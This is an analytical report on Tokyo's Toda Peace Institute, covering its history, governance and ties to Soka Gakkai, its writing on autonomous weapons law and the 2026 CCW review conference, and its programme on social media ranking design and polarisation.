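# The Toda Peace Institute on AI, autonomous weapons and nuclear risk in Asia

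## How the institute was founded, who runs it and how it works

The Toda Peace Institute is a small peace research institute in Tokyo. Daisaku Ikeda, the founding president of Soka Gakkai International (SGI), a worldwide lay Buddhist movement, set it up in 1996 and named it after his teacher, Josei Toda. The institute commissions papers from scholars and brings experts together in closed workshops, mostly on nuclear arms, Northeast Asia, climate and democracy. It started working on artificial intelligence late and does little on it, covering it through the topics of weapons, social media and nuclear deterrence. This work uses two technical terms. An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Nuclear command, control and communications*, or NC3, means the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state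 detects an attack and orders or withholds a nuclear strike.

### Josei Toda and the founding

Toda (1900–58) was an educator who believed that Japan's schools served the state and suppressed independent thought. With Tsunesaburo Makiguchi, a primary school principal, he founded the Value Creating Educational Society, the forerunner of today's Soka Gakkai. In 1943 the military government arrested both men under the Peace Preservation Law, a statute against political dissent. Makiguchi died in prison, but Toda survived and built a grassroots Buddhist movement. The Toda Peace Institute's *History* attributes the persecution to their pacifism and opposition to the war. This is a movement's account of its own founders, so its explanation of their motives may be less reliable than its record of the arrests.

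On 8 September 1957, in the last year of his life, Toda told 50,000 young members at Mitsuzawa Stadium in Yokohama that nuclear weapons should be abolished. He believed these weapons grow out of a destructive streak in all people and threaten everyone's right to live. In *Toward a World Free from Misery* (2016), written while he was the institute's director, Olivier Urbain explains that Toda did not think scrapping the weapons would be enough. People would also have to remove the "claws hidden" in themselves, by which Toda meant the willingness to put humanity's right to live at stake and the desire to dominate others. His argument is why nuclear abolition was on the institute's agenda from the first day. But it is about motives and offers little on how deterrence works or what a treaty should contain, which the institute's authors now mostly argue about.

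Ikeda, born in Tokyo in 1928, took Toda as his mentor as a young man, founded SGI in 1975 and led it until his death in November 2023. The movement reports more than 8 million member households in Japan and nearly 3 million people abroad, according to Newsday. *Peace Institutes Founded*, a page on Ikeda's website, lists the Toda institute among the institutions he founded, along with a research centre he opened in Boston in 1993, a concert association and an art museum. The Toda institute opened on 11 February 1996 as the Toda Institute for Global Peace and Policy Research, with the motto "Dialogue of Civilizations for Global Citizenship".

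### Honolulu, Tokyo and New Zealand

For its first two decades the institute's directors worked in Hawaii. The first, from 1996 to 2008, was Majid Tehranian, an Iranian-born scholar with a Harvard doctorate in political economy and government. The biographical entry *Tehranian, Majid 1937-* lists the University of Hawaii as an employer and a suite on Kapiolani Boulevard in Honolulu as the institute's address. It gives his religion as the Society of Friends (Quakers), although the man who appointed him had founded a Buddhist movement. Tehranian ran large collaborative projects with peace research centres abroad, the longest of them on human security and global governance.

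Urbain succeeded him in 2008 and tied the institute more closely to its founder. He started two research strands. One set out Ikeda's philosophy of peace "in secular humanist and social science terms" and produced three books. The other studied music in peacebuilding, partly with a music research institute that belongs to Ikeda's concert association. A third strand began in 2010 under Kevin Clements, a New Zealand peace researcher. *Promotions at the Toda Institute for Global Peace and Policy Research* (2009) had announced his appointment as Secretary General from 1 October 2009. Clements's team ran regional workshops from Norway to Korea on nuclear abolition, relations in Northeast Asia, the Arab Spring and reconciliation. The institute's programme today is much closer to these topics than to the research on music.

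The institute was in Tokyo from the start, and the evidence doesn't show a clean move there from Honolulu. UIA's *Toda Peace Institute*, an entry in a yearbook of international organisations, gives Tokyo as the place of founding. SourceWatch's *Toda Institute for Global Policy and Peace Research*, a wiki article, points to separate staff lists for Honolulu and Japan in August 2007. The Japanese list includes a managing director, a secretary and an accounting manager who doubled as interpreter, which suggests that administration was in Tokyo and research in Hawaii. In April 2016 Urbain still worked at the Honolulu centre, though the institute's headquarters were by then in Tokyo. The Min-On Music Research Institute's *Research Team* lists a director, evidently Urbain, in "Tokyo and Honolulu" from 2008 to 2017.

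The institute's published history omits the Hawaiian years and doesn't say when or why the Honolulu centre closed. The centre probably wound down around 2017, when Urbain left, but the only evidence for this is the timing. The institute's intellectual direction then moved to New Zealand rather than Tokyo. Clements held a chair at the University of Otago in Dunedin, and the editor of the policy briefs still works in New Zealand.

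### The change of 2017

In 2017 the institute took its present, shorter name and Clements became Director. He had led International Alert, a peacebuilding organisation in London, and the International Peace Research Association, and had directed a conflict resolution institute at George Mason University in the United States. Under him, the institute shifted from books to short papers aimed at officials. In 2016 Urbain had counted over 40 collective works, 20 volumes of a journal and more than 50 conferences and workshops. Soka Gakkai's *Toda Peace Institute Celebrates 25th Anniversary*, from February 2021, reports more than 40 books and 100 policy briefs, so the number of books had hardly changed in five years.

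In October 2020 the institute also launched *Global Outlook*, a series of short signed commentaries, and set up an advisory council of scholars from several countries.

Clements stepped down at the end of 2025, and Stein Tønnesson succeeded him on 1 January 2026. Tønnesson is a Norwegian historian of Vietnam and of peace in East Asia who directed the Peace Research Institute Oslo from 2001 to 2009 and was already the institute's senior research fellow for Northeast Asia. In the announcement by the Toda Peace Institute (2026), he praised Clements, under whom the organisation had "honed its focus on research and publishing", and said he intended to build on that. Clements is still at the institute, where he now works on managing nuclear risk in Northeast Asia, and the Toda Peace Institute's *Kevin Clements* gives his title as Honorary Director and Distinguished Fellow. Tønnesson's old post,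 senior research fellow for peace and security in Northeast Asia, has gone to Kai He, an international relations scholar at Griffith University in Australia who studies China and its relations with the United States. The institute now has three senior people working on Northeast Asia, which is a lot for its size.

### Papers, workshops and a staff of four

On Think Tanks, a database of policy institutes, listed the Toda Peace Institute with a staff of four in 2024, compared with averages of 78 worldwide and 505 in Japan. The institute's *Staff* page also lists four people: a board chair, a managing director, an administrator in Tokyo and the editor in New Zealand. The database gave higher figures for earlier years, 13 in 2019 and six in 2021, but these are weak evidence that the institute has shrunk. The 2021 entry also puts women at 13% of the staff, which is impossible with six people,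 so the way of counting has probably changed.

The small office is productive because people outside it write the papers. A senior research fellow runs each of the five programmes, which cover arms control and cooperative security, climate change and conflict, challenges to democracy, Northeast Asia, and social media and technology (the last under Lisa Schirch). The fellows recruit authors and convene workshops. As is common among think tanks, the policy briefs and reports express their authors' views, not the institute's, so a Toda paper on autonomous weapons does not commit the institute to a position. By early 2026 the numbering had reached Report No. 286, on Yemen. If briefs and reports share one sequence, the institute has published somewhat more than 30 a year since 2021, which is close to the 26, 36 and 23 publications that On Think Tanks counted for 2022, 2023 and 2024. Those counts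 must leave out *Global Outlook*, which alone published more than 36 pieces in 2023.

The workshops are harder to assess, since closed meetings leave few traces and outsiders can seldom tell whether a given meeting changed anyone's mind. The Toda Peace Institute describes them as "multi-track". Track one is official negotiation. *Track-two dialogue* is talk about security between scholars, former officials and other non-officials from different countries, who can try out ideas that their governments could not yet voice. A multi-track meeting mixes the two. The method suits subjects on which governments barely speak to each other, but participants who hold no office cannot commit their governments to anything.

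The institute has also held a yearly public seminar since 2023. According to its Japanese-language site, the fourth was held in Tokyo on 21 February 2026, and its topic was turning the world away from war. The fellows were in the city for their annual strategy meeting on 20 and 21 February.

The advisory council is meant to guide the research and connect the institute with officials and academics. It has no stated power over budgets or appointments. The Toda Peace Institute's *Experts* page listed ten members in April 2026, two for each programme, including the Chinese nuclear policy scholar Tong Zhao and the South Korean political scientist Chung-in Moon. The council's own page, *The Toda International Research Advisory Council (TIRAC)*, lists eight, including a Russian member, Vladimir Baranovsky, who is missing from the longer list. Presumably one of the two pages is out of date. The institute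 also works with better-connected networks. The Toda Peace Institute's *Our Partners* names the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, the European Leadership Network and the East Asia Foundation as current partners, along with a longer list of collaborators that includes the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs and the Soka University Peace Research Institute.

### Money, the board and Soka Gakkai

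The institute does not disclose its donors, budget, accounts or legal form on its pages about its history, staff and partners. On Think Tanks lists its business model as "N/A". Given the institute's founder, the money may well come from Soka Gakkai or bodies close to it, but this is only a guess.

The institute publishes almost as little about its board. It names only the chair, Masashi Nakayama, and the managing director, Masaki Honda. It does not say who else sits on the board, who appoints the members or whether they approve the research programme. A professor of law at Soka University, which Ikeda founded, is also called Masashi Nakayama. The professor's *「平和の文化」と人間の安全保障* ("The culture of peace and human security") interprets one of Ikeda's published dialogues and discusses Ikeda's thought on peace at length. The professor may well be the chair, but the institute gives no affiliation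 for its chair, and the shared name is not enough to confirm it.

The institute calls itself "independent, nonpartisan", and On Think Tanks, drawing on the institute's own website, records "No affiliation". Soka Gakkai, however, called it "an affiliate of the Soka Gakkai" in its 2021 anniversary notice. Other facts suggest that it is an affiliate in the ordinary sense of the word. Its founder, Ikeda, led the movement, and for years one strand of its research was devoted to his ideas. Clements published a book of dialogues with Ikeda in 2019. When the Toda Peace Institute (2026) marked its thirtieth anniversary, it pointed readers to an interview with its new director, Tønnesson, in Soka Gakkai's newspaper, the *Seikyo Shimbun*. Tønnesson recalled visiting Japan in 2002 to present Ikeda with an award for contributions to peace studies, and praised Ikeda's willingness to listen.

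So far as the institute has answered this question, it has done so through the way it works. Urbain wrote that it offers a space where scholars can "discuss freely", and authors sign their papers and are responsible for them. Three of its four directors, Tehranian, Clements and Tønnesson, made their careers in universities and peace research institutes outside the movement. Much of the institute's work, such as that on the Taliban or German coalition politics, has no visible connection with Buddhism or Ikeda.

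These points carry weight, but they resolve only part of the doubt, because authors may write freely while the choice of subjects and authors still follows the founder's interests. Nuclear abolition, for example, was Toda's cause and then Ikeda's, and the institute has published repeatedly on the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapons, which Ikeda also appealed against, might be another example. This doesn't make any given paper wrong, but readers should not treat the institute and SGI as two separate sources when they agree. Without published accounts, readers cannot check whether the institution itself is independent, so the word "independent" is mainly a claim about its editorial practice, which they can check paper by paper.

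There is little evidence of the institute's influence. The UIA yearbook records a formal association with the UN's Department of Global Communications, which handles public information, but this doesn't show that anyone at the UN has acted on a Toda paper. Clements has advised the governments of New Zealand, Australia, Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands, but he had already done so when he joined in 2009, so the credit is his rather than the institute's. The anniversary accounts of 2016 and 2021 count conferences, books and briefs but cite no government decision that followed from them. Nor does the institute have a large public audience, as On Think Tanks found it had 524 Twitter followers in 2025. This lack of evidence proves little, because the institute works through private meetings with officials and scholars, and any influence it has there would seldom be cited.

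### How much of the work concerns AI

The *Global Outlook* commentaries listed on the Toda Peace Institute's Japanese site in April 2026 give a rough measure of how much the institute publishes on each subject. Of about 325 titles, four (a little over 1%) concern AI, drones or autonomous weapons: "Artificial Intelligence Wars", "Regulating Autonomous Weapons Systems", "Artificial Intelligence Is a Threat to Society" and "Drone Technology and the Future of Nuclear Weapons". A fifth, on the UN's role in restraining "the dark side of emerging technology", is borderline. Climate change and nuclear weapons have dozens of titles each.

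The listing is probably incomplete. The numbers on its images run up to 422, which suggests that around a hundred commentaries are missing. Even if ten of those were about AI, the share would only rise to 14 in 422, or just over 3%. Counting by title also misses a commentary on a nuclear crisis that includes three paragraphs on AI, and seven or eight others on social media or disinformation that partly concern the algorithms that choose what users see. The count also excludes the longer briefs and reports. Still, no plausible correction would make AI one of the institute's main subjects. Its writers have mostly come to AI from arms control, peacebuilding and the study of democracy, and they ask the questions of those fields.

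## Autonomous weapons, from Ikeda's appeals to the 2026 treaty conference

### Ikeda's call for a ban

Ikeda took up autonomous weapons several years before the institute published a policy brief on them. For decades he issued an annual peace proposal, a long appeal to governments and the UN. His *2019 Peace Proposal* (2019), dated 26 January, has a section demanding a treaty against "all lethal autonomous weapon systems". He traced his position to 2014, when diplomats held their first informal expert meeting on these weapons and he discussed them with Kevin Clements, then the institute's Secretary General. He writes that he "reiterated" the need to outlaw them in that conversation, so he may have made the demand earlier.

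Some of Ikeda's reasons were practical. States that can fight without sending people may resort to force more readily. Weapons run by AI may also do things that nobody foresaw or can explain, which he saw as a difference from older automatic weapons such as landmines.

But Ikeda gave most weight to what he called an "ethical disconnect" between the person who starts an attack and the killing itself. He illustrated this with a story from Richard von Weizsäcker, later president of Germany, who fought in the Second World War as a young infantryman. On a night march, Weizsäcker's column met a line of Russian soldiers coming the other way, and the two sides passed each other in silence without firing. Ikeda asked whether a war between AI-controlled weapons would leave room for such a moment, or for remorse afterwards.

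This argument is more about mercy than law, and it would hold even if the machines never made a mistake. That gives it some force against the usual defence of autonomous weapons, that they will be more accurate than soldiers. Still, it proves less than Ikeda wanted. Artillery crews also seldom see the people they kill, and soldiers who do see them sometimes kill out of fear or revenge, which machines do not feel. The story of the night march is evidence that people sometimes show restraint, but it doesn't establish that they often do.

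Ikeda asked states to convene a negotiating conference promptly and to ban the development and use of autonomous weapons. He appealed to the 26 states that had called for a ban at an April 2018 meeting, and to countries such as Japan, which had announced that February that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. In an interview in World Tribune's *Buddhist Leader Urges Halt to Nuclear and AI Weapons*, he said the ban had to come before any atrocity. SGI joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, in 2018.

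### The argument of Policy Brief No. 95

In October 2020 the institute published Kimiaki Kawai's *Emerging Technologies Challenge International Humanitarian Law* as its Policy Brief No. 95. Kawai was SGI's director of peace and human rights before he joined the institute in 2019, so the brief is hardly an independent check on Ikeda's views. Unlike Ikeda's appeals, though, it surveys the law and stops short of demanding a ban.

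Kawai starts from international humanitarian law, which limits how states and armed groups may fight, including which weapons they may use and against whom. In 1996 the International Court of Justice singled out two "cardinal" rules. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and aim only at combatants and other military targets, and they must not cause combatants suffering that no legitimate military goal requires. The law bans any weapon that by its nature cannot be used within these rules, while other weapons are lawful but each use of them must follow the rules. Attackers must also take precautions to spare civilians, and must not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

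Kawai thinks this structure holds for a drone with a remote pilot, because a person chose the target and investigators can trace that person. He has two doubts about autonomous weapons. The machine may be unable to follow the rules in practice, and it is unclear who is responsible when it breaks them, since criminal responsibility falls on human beings and cannot readily pass to a weapon.

Kawai then looks at existing law on new weapons. One provision is the Martens Clause, a fallback under which the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" protect people where no treaty rule applies. Another is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. He notes that 174 states belonged to the protocol in 2020,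 but the United States, India, Pakistan and Israel did not. Each member also interprets Article 36 for itself.

Kawai's main claim is that judicial remedies come after the event, since courts resolve cases that have already occurred and typically award compensation. He takes the term "risk society" from the sociologist Ulrich Beck to describe societies whose own science and technology produce their gravest dangers. People could once treat risk as a calculable hazard spread across a group, but nobody can grasp the scale of damage from these newer dangers beforehand, and compensation may come too late to be a remedy. Kawai compares them to nuclear weapons, citing a 2013 conference in Oslo which concluded that probably no state could cope with the humanitarian emergency after a detonation. States may therefore have to regulate some weapons before any harm occurs, or even before they exist.

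The claim is too broad if it covers humanitarian law as a whole. Article 36 reviews and the duty of precaution both apply before anyone is hurt, and states banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them. Kawai's own account supports a sounder complaint, that the forward-looking parts of the law leave each state to judge itself. The nuclear comparison is also weak for a single drone, whose mistake kills the people in one vehicle, though it fits better when an army has thousands of drones.

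Kawai's recommendations are thin. He offers no treaty text, only three grounds on which states could justify new rules: a weapon's lack of military necessity, its effect on human dignity, and the management of its risks. The United States told the International Court of Justice in 1995 that a weapon causing great suffering was not unlawful if the mission required it. Kawai objects that this would permit virtually any weapon, and wants states to weigh a weapon's effects and consider alternatives. He would also give scientists, companies and civil society a part in making the rules. He asks, but does not answer, how much states should be willing to give up when a rule also restricts civilian uses of the same technology. The brief gives about as much space to enhanced soldiers and nano-weapons as to autonomous weapons, which may be why it never examines the use of a particular weapon in a specific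 strike.

### A mistaken strike, step by step

Suppose an army buys a drone that circles over a road for an hour and attacks any vehicle its software classifies as a military truck. The drone then destroys a lorry carrying farm workers.

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, an army's lawyers review a drone before it enters service. In tests, its software recognised 98 of every 100 military trucks and wrongly flagged 2 of every 100 civilian vehicles. The lawyers would probably approve it, since a weapon with that record is not indiscriminate by nature. But the share of strikes that hit civilians depends on the traffic. On a supply road where half the vehicles are military, 1,000 passing vehicles produce 490 correct strikes and 10 mistaken ones, so 2% of strikes hit civilians. On a country road where one vehicle in twenty is military, 1,000 vehicles produce 49 correct strikes and 19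 mistaken ones, so 28% hit civilians. The lawyers therefore cannot determine whether the drone's use is lawful by reviewing the drone alone.

The commander who launches it therefore makes the decision that matters most. She chooses the road, the hour and the type of target, and her duty of precaution requires her to find out what traffic to expect. She can do this properly only if somebody has told her the error rates and how the testers arrived at them. At the moment of the attack, the software classes the lorry as a truck and the drone strikes without any further human decision.

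If the strike broke the law, the state may owe compensation. Finding a guilty person is harder, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and the commander believed the drone would attack trucks. The programmers did their work long before, far from the road, and the lawyers relied on the tests. Part of this gap in responsibility is not new, since a human pilot who made the same honest mistake would usually escape conviction too. But investigators can ask a pilot what he saw, and they may get no usable explanation from the software. Every copy of the drone also has the same fault, so each launch may look reasonable even as the total number of civilian deaths grows large. Kawai's "risk society" adds something to the ordinary law here.

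The United States holds that existing law is enough. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* ("No agreement to open talks on binding rules for autonomous weapons", 2026), a Japanese news report on the Geneva talks, the US argued in a working paper of 4 November 2026 that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. Kawai himself cites the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, who saw no scientific basis for assuming that human perception is always more reliable than a machine's.

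The lorry case supports much of this. A commander who knowingly sends the drone over the country road breaks an existing rule. But nobody outside the army can check the test figures here, and no agreed rule limits how large an area such a drone may search or for how long. New rules could fill both gaps without banning the drone. They could also be non-binding, which the United States prefers because states can revise such rules quickly, but a government can abandon them just as quickly.

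### Tokyo in 2020 and Japan's position

The institute brought some of these views together on 19 December 2020 at a Japanese-language symposium held with the Platform for Security and Emerging Technologies. The speakers met at the institute in Tokyo, with Tatsujiro Suzuki of Nagasaki University as moderator, and about 100 people took part online. The Toda Peace Institute's *Online Symposium "Examining Norms and Regulations for Emerging-Technology Weapons"* (2020) lists officials, experts, activists and graduate students among the online participants.

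Ambassador Nobushige Takamizawa, the keynote speaker, listed the questions the Japanese government was working on: how to define these weapons, what "lethality" and "meaningful human control" mean, how far rules should reach, and how states could build confidence in one another. Kanae Doi of Human Rights Watch wanted a ban and presented the elements of a treaty, which her organisation and a Harvard law clinic had published that October. Kawai repeated his point that humanitarian law deals with what has happened, and that states must now ask what may happen. His point supports acting early, but does not necessarily favour Doi's treaty over a lighter rule. The fourth speaker, Tomohiro Inagaki of Hiroshima University, added that people should examine the risks of civilian uses as well as military ones. The institute's summary records no exchange between the speakers, so it is hard to tell whether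 any of them changed position.

Japan's position was more definite four years later. In a paper to the UN of 24 May 2024, Japan (2024) repeated that it did not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons that "operate completely without human involvement". It wanted all states to forbid such weapons, along with any that cannot comply with humanitarian law. For other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of operations. The lorry case requires much the same limits. Japan also agreed with Kawai about responsibility. Both relied on the principle, which states had adopted in 2019, that accountability cannot pass to machines.

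The word "completely" greatly narrows Japan's ban. A commander chose the road and launched the drone that destroyed the lorry, so Japan could regulate that drone but would probably not prohibit it. Japan also differed sharply from Ikeda and Doi on the form of the rules. It wrote that what was needed was "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules". It argued that rules work only if the technologically advanced states accept them, and it wanted to keep the talks in a forum that decides by consensus. In 2019 Ikeda had hoped Japan would help with a treaty, partly because it had promised not to build these weapons. Japan still held to that promise in 2024, but it was not asking for a treaty.

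### SGI's statement of July 2026

That forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 members. States add a separate protocol to it for each type of weapon. SGI's Global Perspectives Committee issued a statement on 23 July 2026, ahead of the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. The statement is the movement's appeal, not a paper of the institute, although it quotes Ikeda's 2014 conversation with Clements.

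SGI's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) demands an international framework and "above all" a ban on systems designed to select and attack human beings. This is narrower than Ikeda's 2019 demand for a comprehensive prohibition. It follows a March 2026 proposal by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and brings SGI closer to what governments were discussing. By SGI's count, the number of states ready to negotiate a binding instrument grew from 42 in September 2025 to 70 in March 2026.

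Some of SGI's reasons are new since 2019. It warns that these weapons reduce people to data, that algorithms can reproduce ethnic and racial bias, and that a system might attack people because it has classed their group as criminal. The bias argument applies most directly to the proposed ban on antipersonnel systems, because a machine that targets people must infer from appearance or behaviour who is a fighter. It applies less to a drone built to attack lorries. Such a drone might fall outside the ban even though it kills the people inside, so a treaty would still need limits on where and how armies use it.

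SGI also responds to the claim that precise weapons spare civilians by asking whether states would accept such weapons if an enemy used them against their own people. The question is a reasonable test of fairness, but it doesn't refute the claim, because someone facing attack might well prefer an accurate weapon to an inaccurate one. The better answer is that a weapon that is accurate in tests may not be accurate in the field, as the two roads show.

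### What the Review Conference decided

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. On 29 October a UN General Assembly committee had urged CCW members to move to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. In the General Assembly a majority suffices, but in the CCW a single state can block a decision. 日本時事新聞 compares the main proposals with the result:

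| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Final decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

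Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the compromise had clear majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening, delegations had bracketed all its operative parts as disputed. Friday's draft included the term "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both were gone, and the states had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

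Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his account of the closed session rests partly on what delegates said in the corridors. Other reports broadly support his account. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, also blames Russia for the failure to open formal negotiations, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed both Russia and the United States. The official final document names no objectors.

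The decision is a modest step forward. In 2023 the expert group was asked only to collect "elements" for a text, and now it must write the text itself. The conference also endorsed the elements the group had agreed in September. According to these, states should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human command, limit where and for how long they operate, and guard against "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine's judgement too much. But the ICRC complained that the group had merely restated general principles. The group had left out bans on weapons that target people and on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, though the second ban had wide support.

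Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that some would focus on what it lacked. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Ikeda hoped for action before anyone used these weapons, but it may already be too late for that. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike on their own had appeared in a few conflicts.

The result is close, at least in form, to what Japan asked for in 2024, with talks by consensus and no commitment to binding rules. 日本時事新聞 found no published record of what Japan said at the conference, but defended Japan's caution. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so Japan could be bound by limits that North Korea, Russia and China had not accepted. Løvold, by contrast, argues that states wanting a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. Such a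 treaty could set a standard without the major military powers, but it would not restrain their weapons. The expert group next meets on 1 March 2027. It can recommend a binding protocol in 2028 only if neither Russia nor the United States objects.

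## Social media, AI and democratic government

The institute came to civilian AI through its work on social media. Lisa Schirch, a peace researcher at the University of Notre Dame in the United States, still seems to run its programme on social media, technology and peacebuilding. The institute's page *Lisa Schirch* listed her as the programme's director in April 2026, and in August the programme's page still gave her as the contact for prospective authors. The programme's work began in 2016, according to the Kroc Institute, the peace studies institute at Notre Dame where she teaches.

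### From case studies to platform design

In 2019 the programme published briefs on how social media affected conflicts in ten places, from Latin America to Northern Ireland. That November the contributors met 30 practitioners, scholars and students in San Diego, and the Toda Peace Institute's *Social Media Impacts on Conflict Dynamics* (2020) drew the results together. Schirch's book *Social Media Impacts on Conflict and Democracy* followed in 2021, with thirteen case studies, according to *Lisa Schirch*, her faculty profile at the Keough School of Global Affairs. Case studies can show how people used Facebook during a conflict, but it is hard to tell from them whether the conflict would have gone differently without it.

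Since then Schirch has written less about what people post and more about how companies design the platforms. Her central claim is that a platform's design, as well as its content, drives conflict. In *Toward Prosocial Tech Design Governance*, Schirch, Slachmuijlder and Iyer (2023) borrow a comparison from the journalist Maria Ressa, who likens removing harmful posts to cleaning a dirty stream one glass at a time. Schirch (2025) complains in *The case for prosocial tech design governance* that most laws still require platforms to remove content quickly but do not address their design.

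### How ranking could lead to conflict

Schirch (2025), in *Blueprint on Prosocial Tech Design Governance*, gives the fullest account of how social media deepens social division. Many platforms earn their money from advertising, so they try to keep people on them as long as possible and measure success by daily users, time spent and clicks. Their ranking software predicts which posts will hold a user's attention and shows those first. Extreme posts often draw more reactions than kind ones. Likes and comments work as a public score, so people learn which posts get reactions, and some become more provocative. Divisions harden, and a polarised society is less able to deal with problems such as migration or climate change. The most serious effects Schirch lists are recruitment by violent extremists and calls for violence.

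In a hypothetical example of how the loop builds on itself, a local councillor publishes two posts, one explaining the budget and one mocking the rival party. Of every 100 people who see each post, 2 react to the budget post and 6 to the mocking one. The platform first shows each post to 1,000 people, which produces 20 reactions to the budget post and 60 to the mocking one, and then divides another 40,000 views between them in the same proportion. The budget post ends up with 11,000 views and 220 reactions, and the mocking post with 31,000 views and 1,860 reactions. Readers are three times as likely to react to the mocking post, but it gets more than eight times as many reactions because the platform also shows it to more people.

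Now suppose the platform asks viewers whether each post was worth their time, and twice as many say yes for the budget post as for the insult. If the platform divides the 40,000 views in that proportion, the budget post gets about 27,700 views in all and the insult about 14,300. The insult still draws more reactions, roughly 860 against 550. A different ranking would reduce the reward for hostility but not eliminate it, because part of it comes from the audience.

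### How strong is the evidence?

The early steps have some support. *Orienting AI Toward Peace* (Stray 2023) cites a 2021 study by Yu and colleagues in which negative posts about an opposing group got the most engagement. It is harder to establish that seeing such posts makes people hate the other side. In the best-known test, academics working with Meta gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that these users spent less time on the platforms, but their feelings about the other party did not measurably change. But in a smaller experiment on X during the 2024 campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reranked the feeds of about 1,250 volunteers for ten days, and those who saw less partisan hostility rated the other party about two points more warmly on a 100-point scale.

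Both experiments changed what some people read, but everyone else kept posting for the same rewards, so neither can show whether ranking changes what people write, which is half of Schirch's mechanism. A simulation comes closer to testing a whole network. In a 2025 newsletter, Project Liberty, a group that wants users to control their own data, described a simulated social network whose users were all chatbots. It soon developed echo chambers and amplified extreme posts, and the researchers suspected that the architecture of social media was the cause. The result fits Schirch's claim, but the chatbots had learned from human writing and may just have copied human habits.

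Schirch writes that "Digital harms stem from design." The evidence supports the weaker claim that design adds to hostility that also has other causes. Nobody has measured well how much it adds.

Violence is the hardest step to test, and the institute's example is Myanmar. Ryan (2025) writes in *Democracy in the Digital Age* that the platforms' moderation software missed hate speech in local languages there, which contributed to violence. He blames poor language support and a business model that put engagement before safety. But missing hate speech is a failure of moderation, and Schirch thinks moderation already gets too much attention. More moderators who could read the local languages might have helped without any change to how posts were ranked.

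Stein Tønnesson, now the Toda Peace Institute's director, led a project on social media in Myanmar's armed conflicts from 2018 to 2020 with the Myanmar Institute for Peace and Security, according to his Toda profile, *Stein Tønnesson*. He co-wrote two articles from the project, both published in 2022. One is about ceasefires that exclude some armed groups. The other, "Pretending to be States", is about armed groups' use of Facebook, and its title suggests that they deliberately used the platform to look like governments. If so, Facebook's ranking of posts does not fully explain why they used it. The profile does not connect the project with the Toda institute, so it was probably not the institute's own research.

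### The Council on Technology and Social Cohesion

Schirch pursues the design argument mainly through the Council on Technology and Social Cohesion, a coalition of peacebuilders and people who build technology. In *A Roadmap for Collaboration on Technology and Social Cohesion*, Schirch (2023) traces the Council to a working group formed in 2020. Its members included the Toda Institute, the University of Notre Dame, Braver Angels, the Alliance for Peacebuilding, More in Common, Search for Common Ground and the Center for Humane Technology. In the Blueprint, however, she dates the idea for the Council to a 2021 podcast. The Council launched at a conference in San Francisco in February 2023. The Kroc Institute puts attendance at 250, while the Blueprint gives 350.

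The institute funded the year-long research project behind the Roadmap, for which Schirch drew on nearly 60 interviews, and it co-sponsored the conference and co-published the Blueprint. Schirch is one of the Council's three co-chairs and directs the Notre Dame laboratory that was the Blueprint's third publisher, so the three publishers are not three independent endorsements. The consultation behind the Blueprint is also somewhat smaller than it looks. Schirch counts 12 workshops in one place and 8 in another, and the 12 events she lists include a law school panel and meetings with congressional offices.

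In the Blueprint she compares platforms to buildings, which must meet a safety code and can earn voluntary certificates for doing better. She proposes five tiers of "prosocial" design, meaning design that helps people deal with each other decently:

| Tier | What changes | Example | Effect on the advertising business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safety, privacy and user control | Users can opt out of infinite scroll | None, according to Schirch |
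| 2 | Prompts, buttons and deliberate delays | WhatsApp limits message forwarding | None, according to Schirch |
| 3 | Ranking | Software favours posts that opposing groups both accept | May reduce engagement |
| 4 | The purpose of the platform | A site for public decisions | Public or private funding replaces most advertising |
| 5 | Control over the feed | Users choose an outside company to filter their feed | Large platforms lose some control |

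The first tier would cost companies more than she suggests. She starts with the Neely Design Code, nine minimum standards from the University of Southern California. One standard would have platforms optimise for what users consider good quality instead of for viewing time, comments and shares. That would change the advertising business considerably, and it is also the standard most directly relevant to the mechanism.

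Besides the tiers, she wants audits of platforms, legal protection for independent researchers, stronger competition law and perhaps a tax on each platform's "polarization footprint". The tax would need a reliable measure of how much a platform divides people, and in 2023 she called such measures "nascent".

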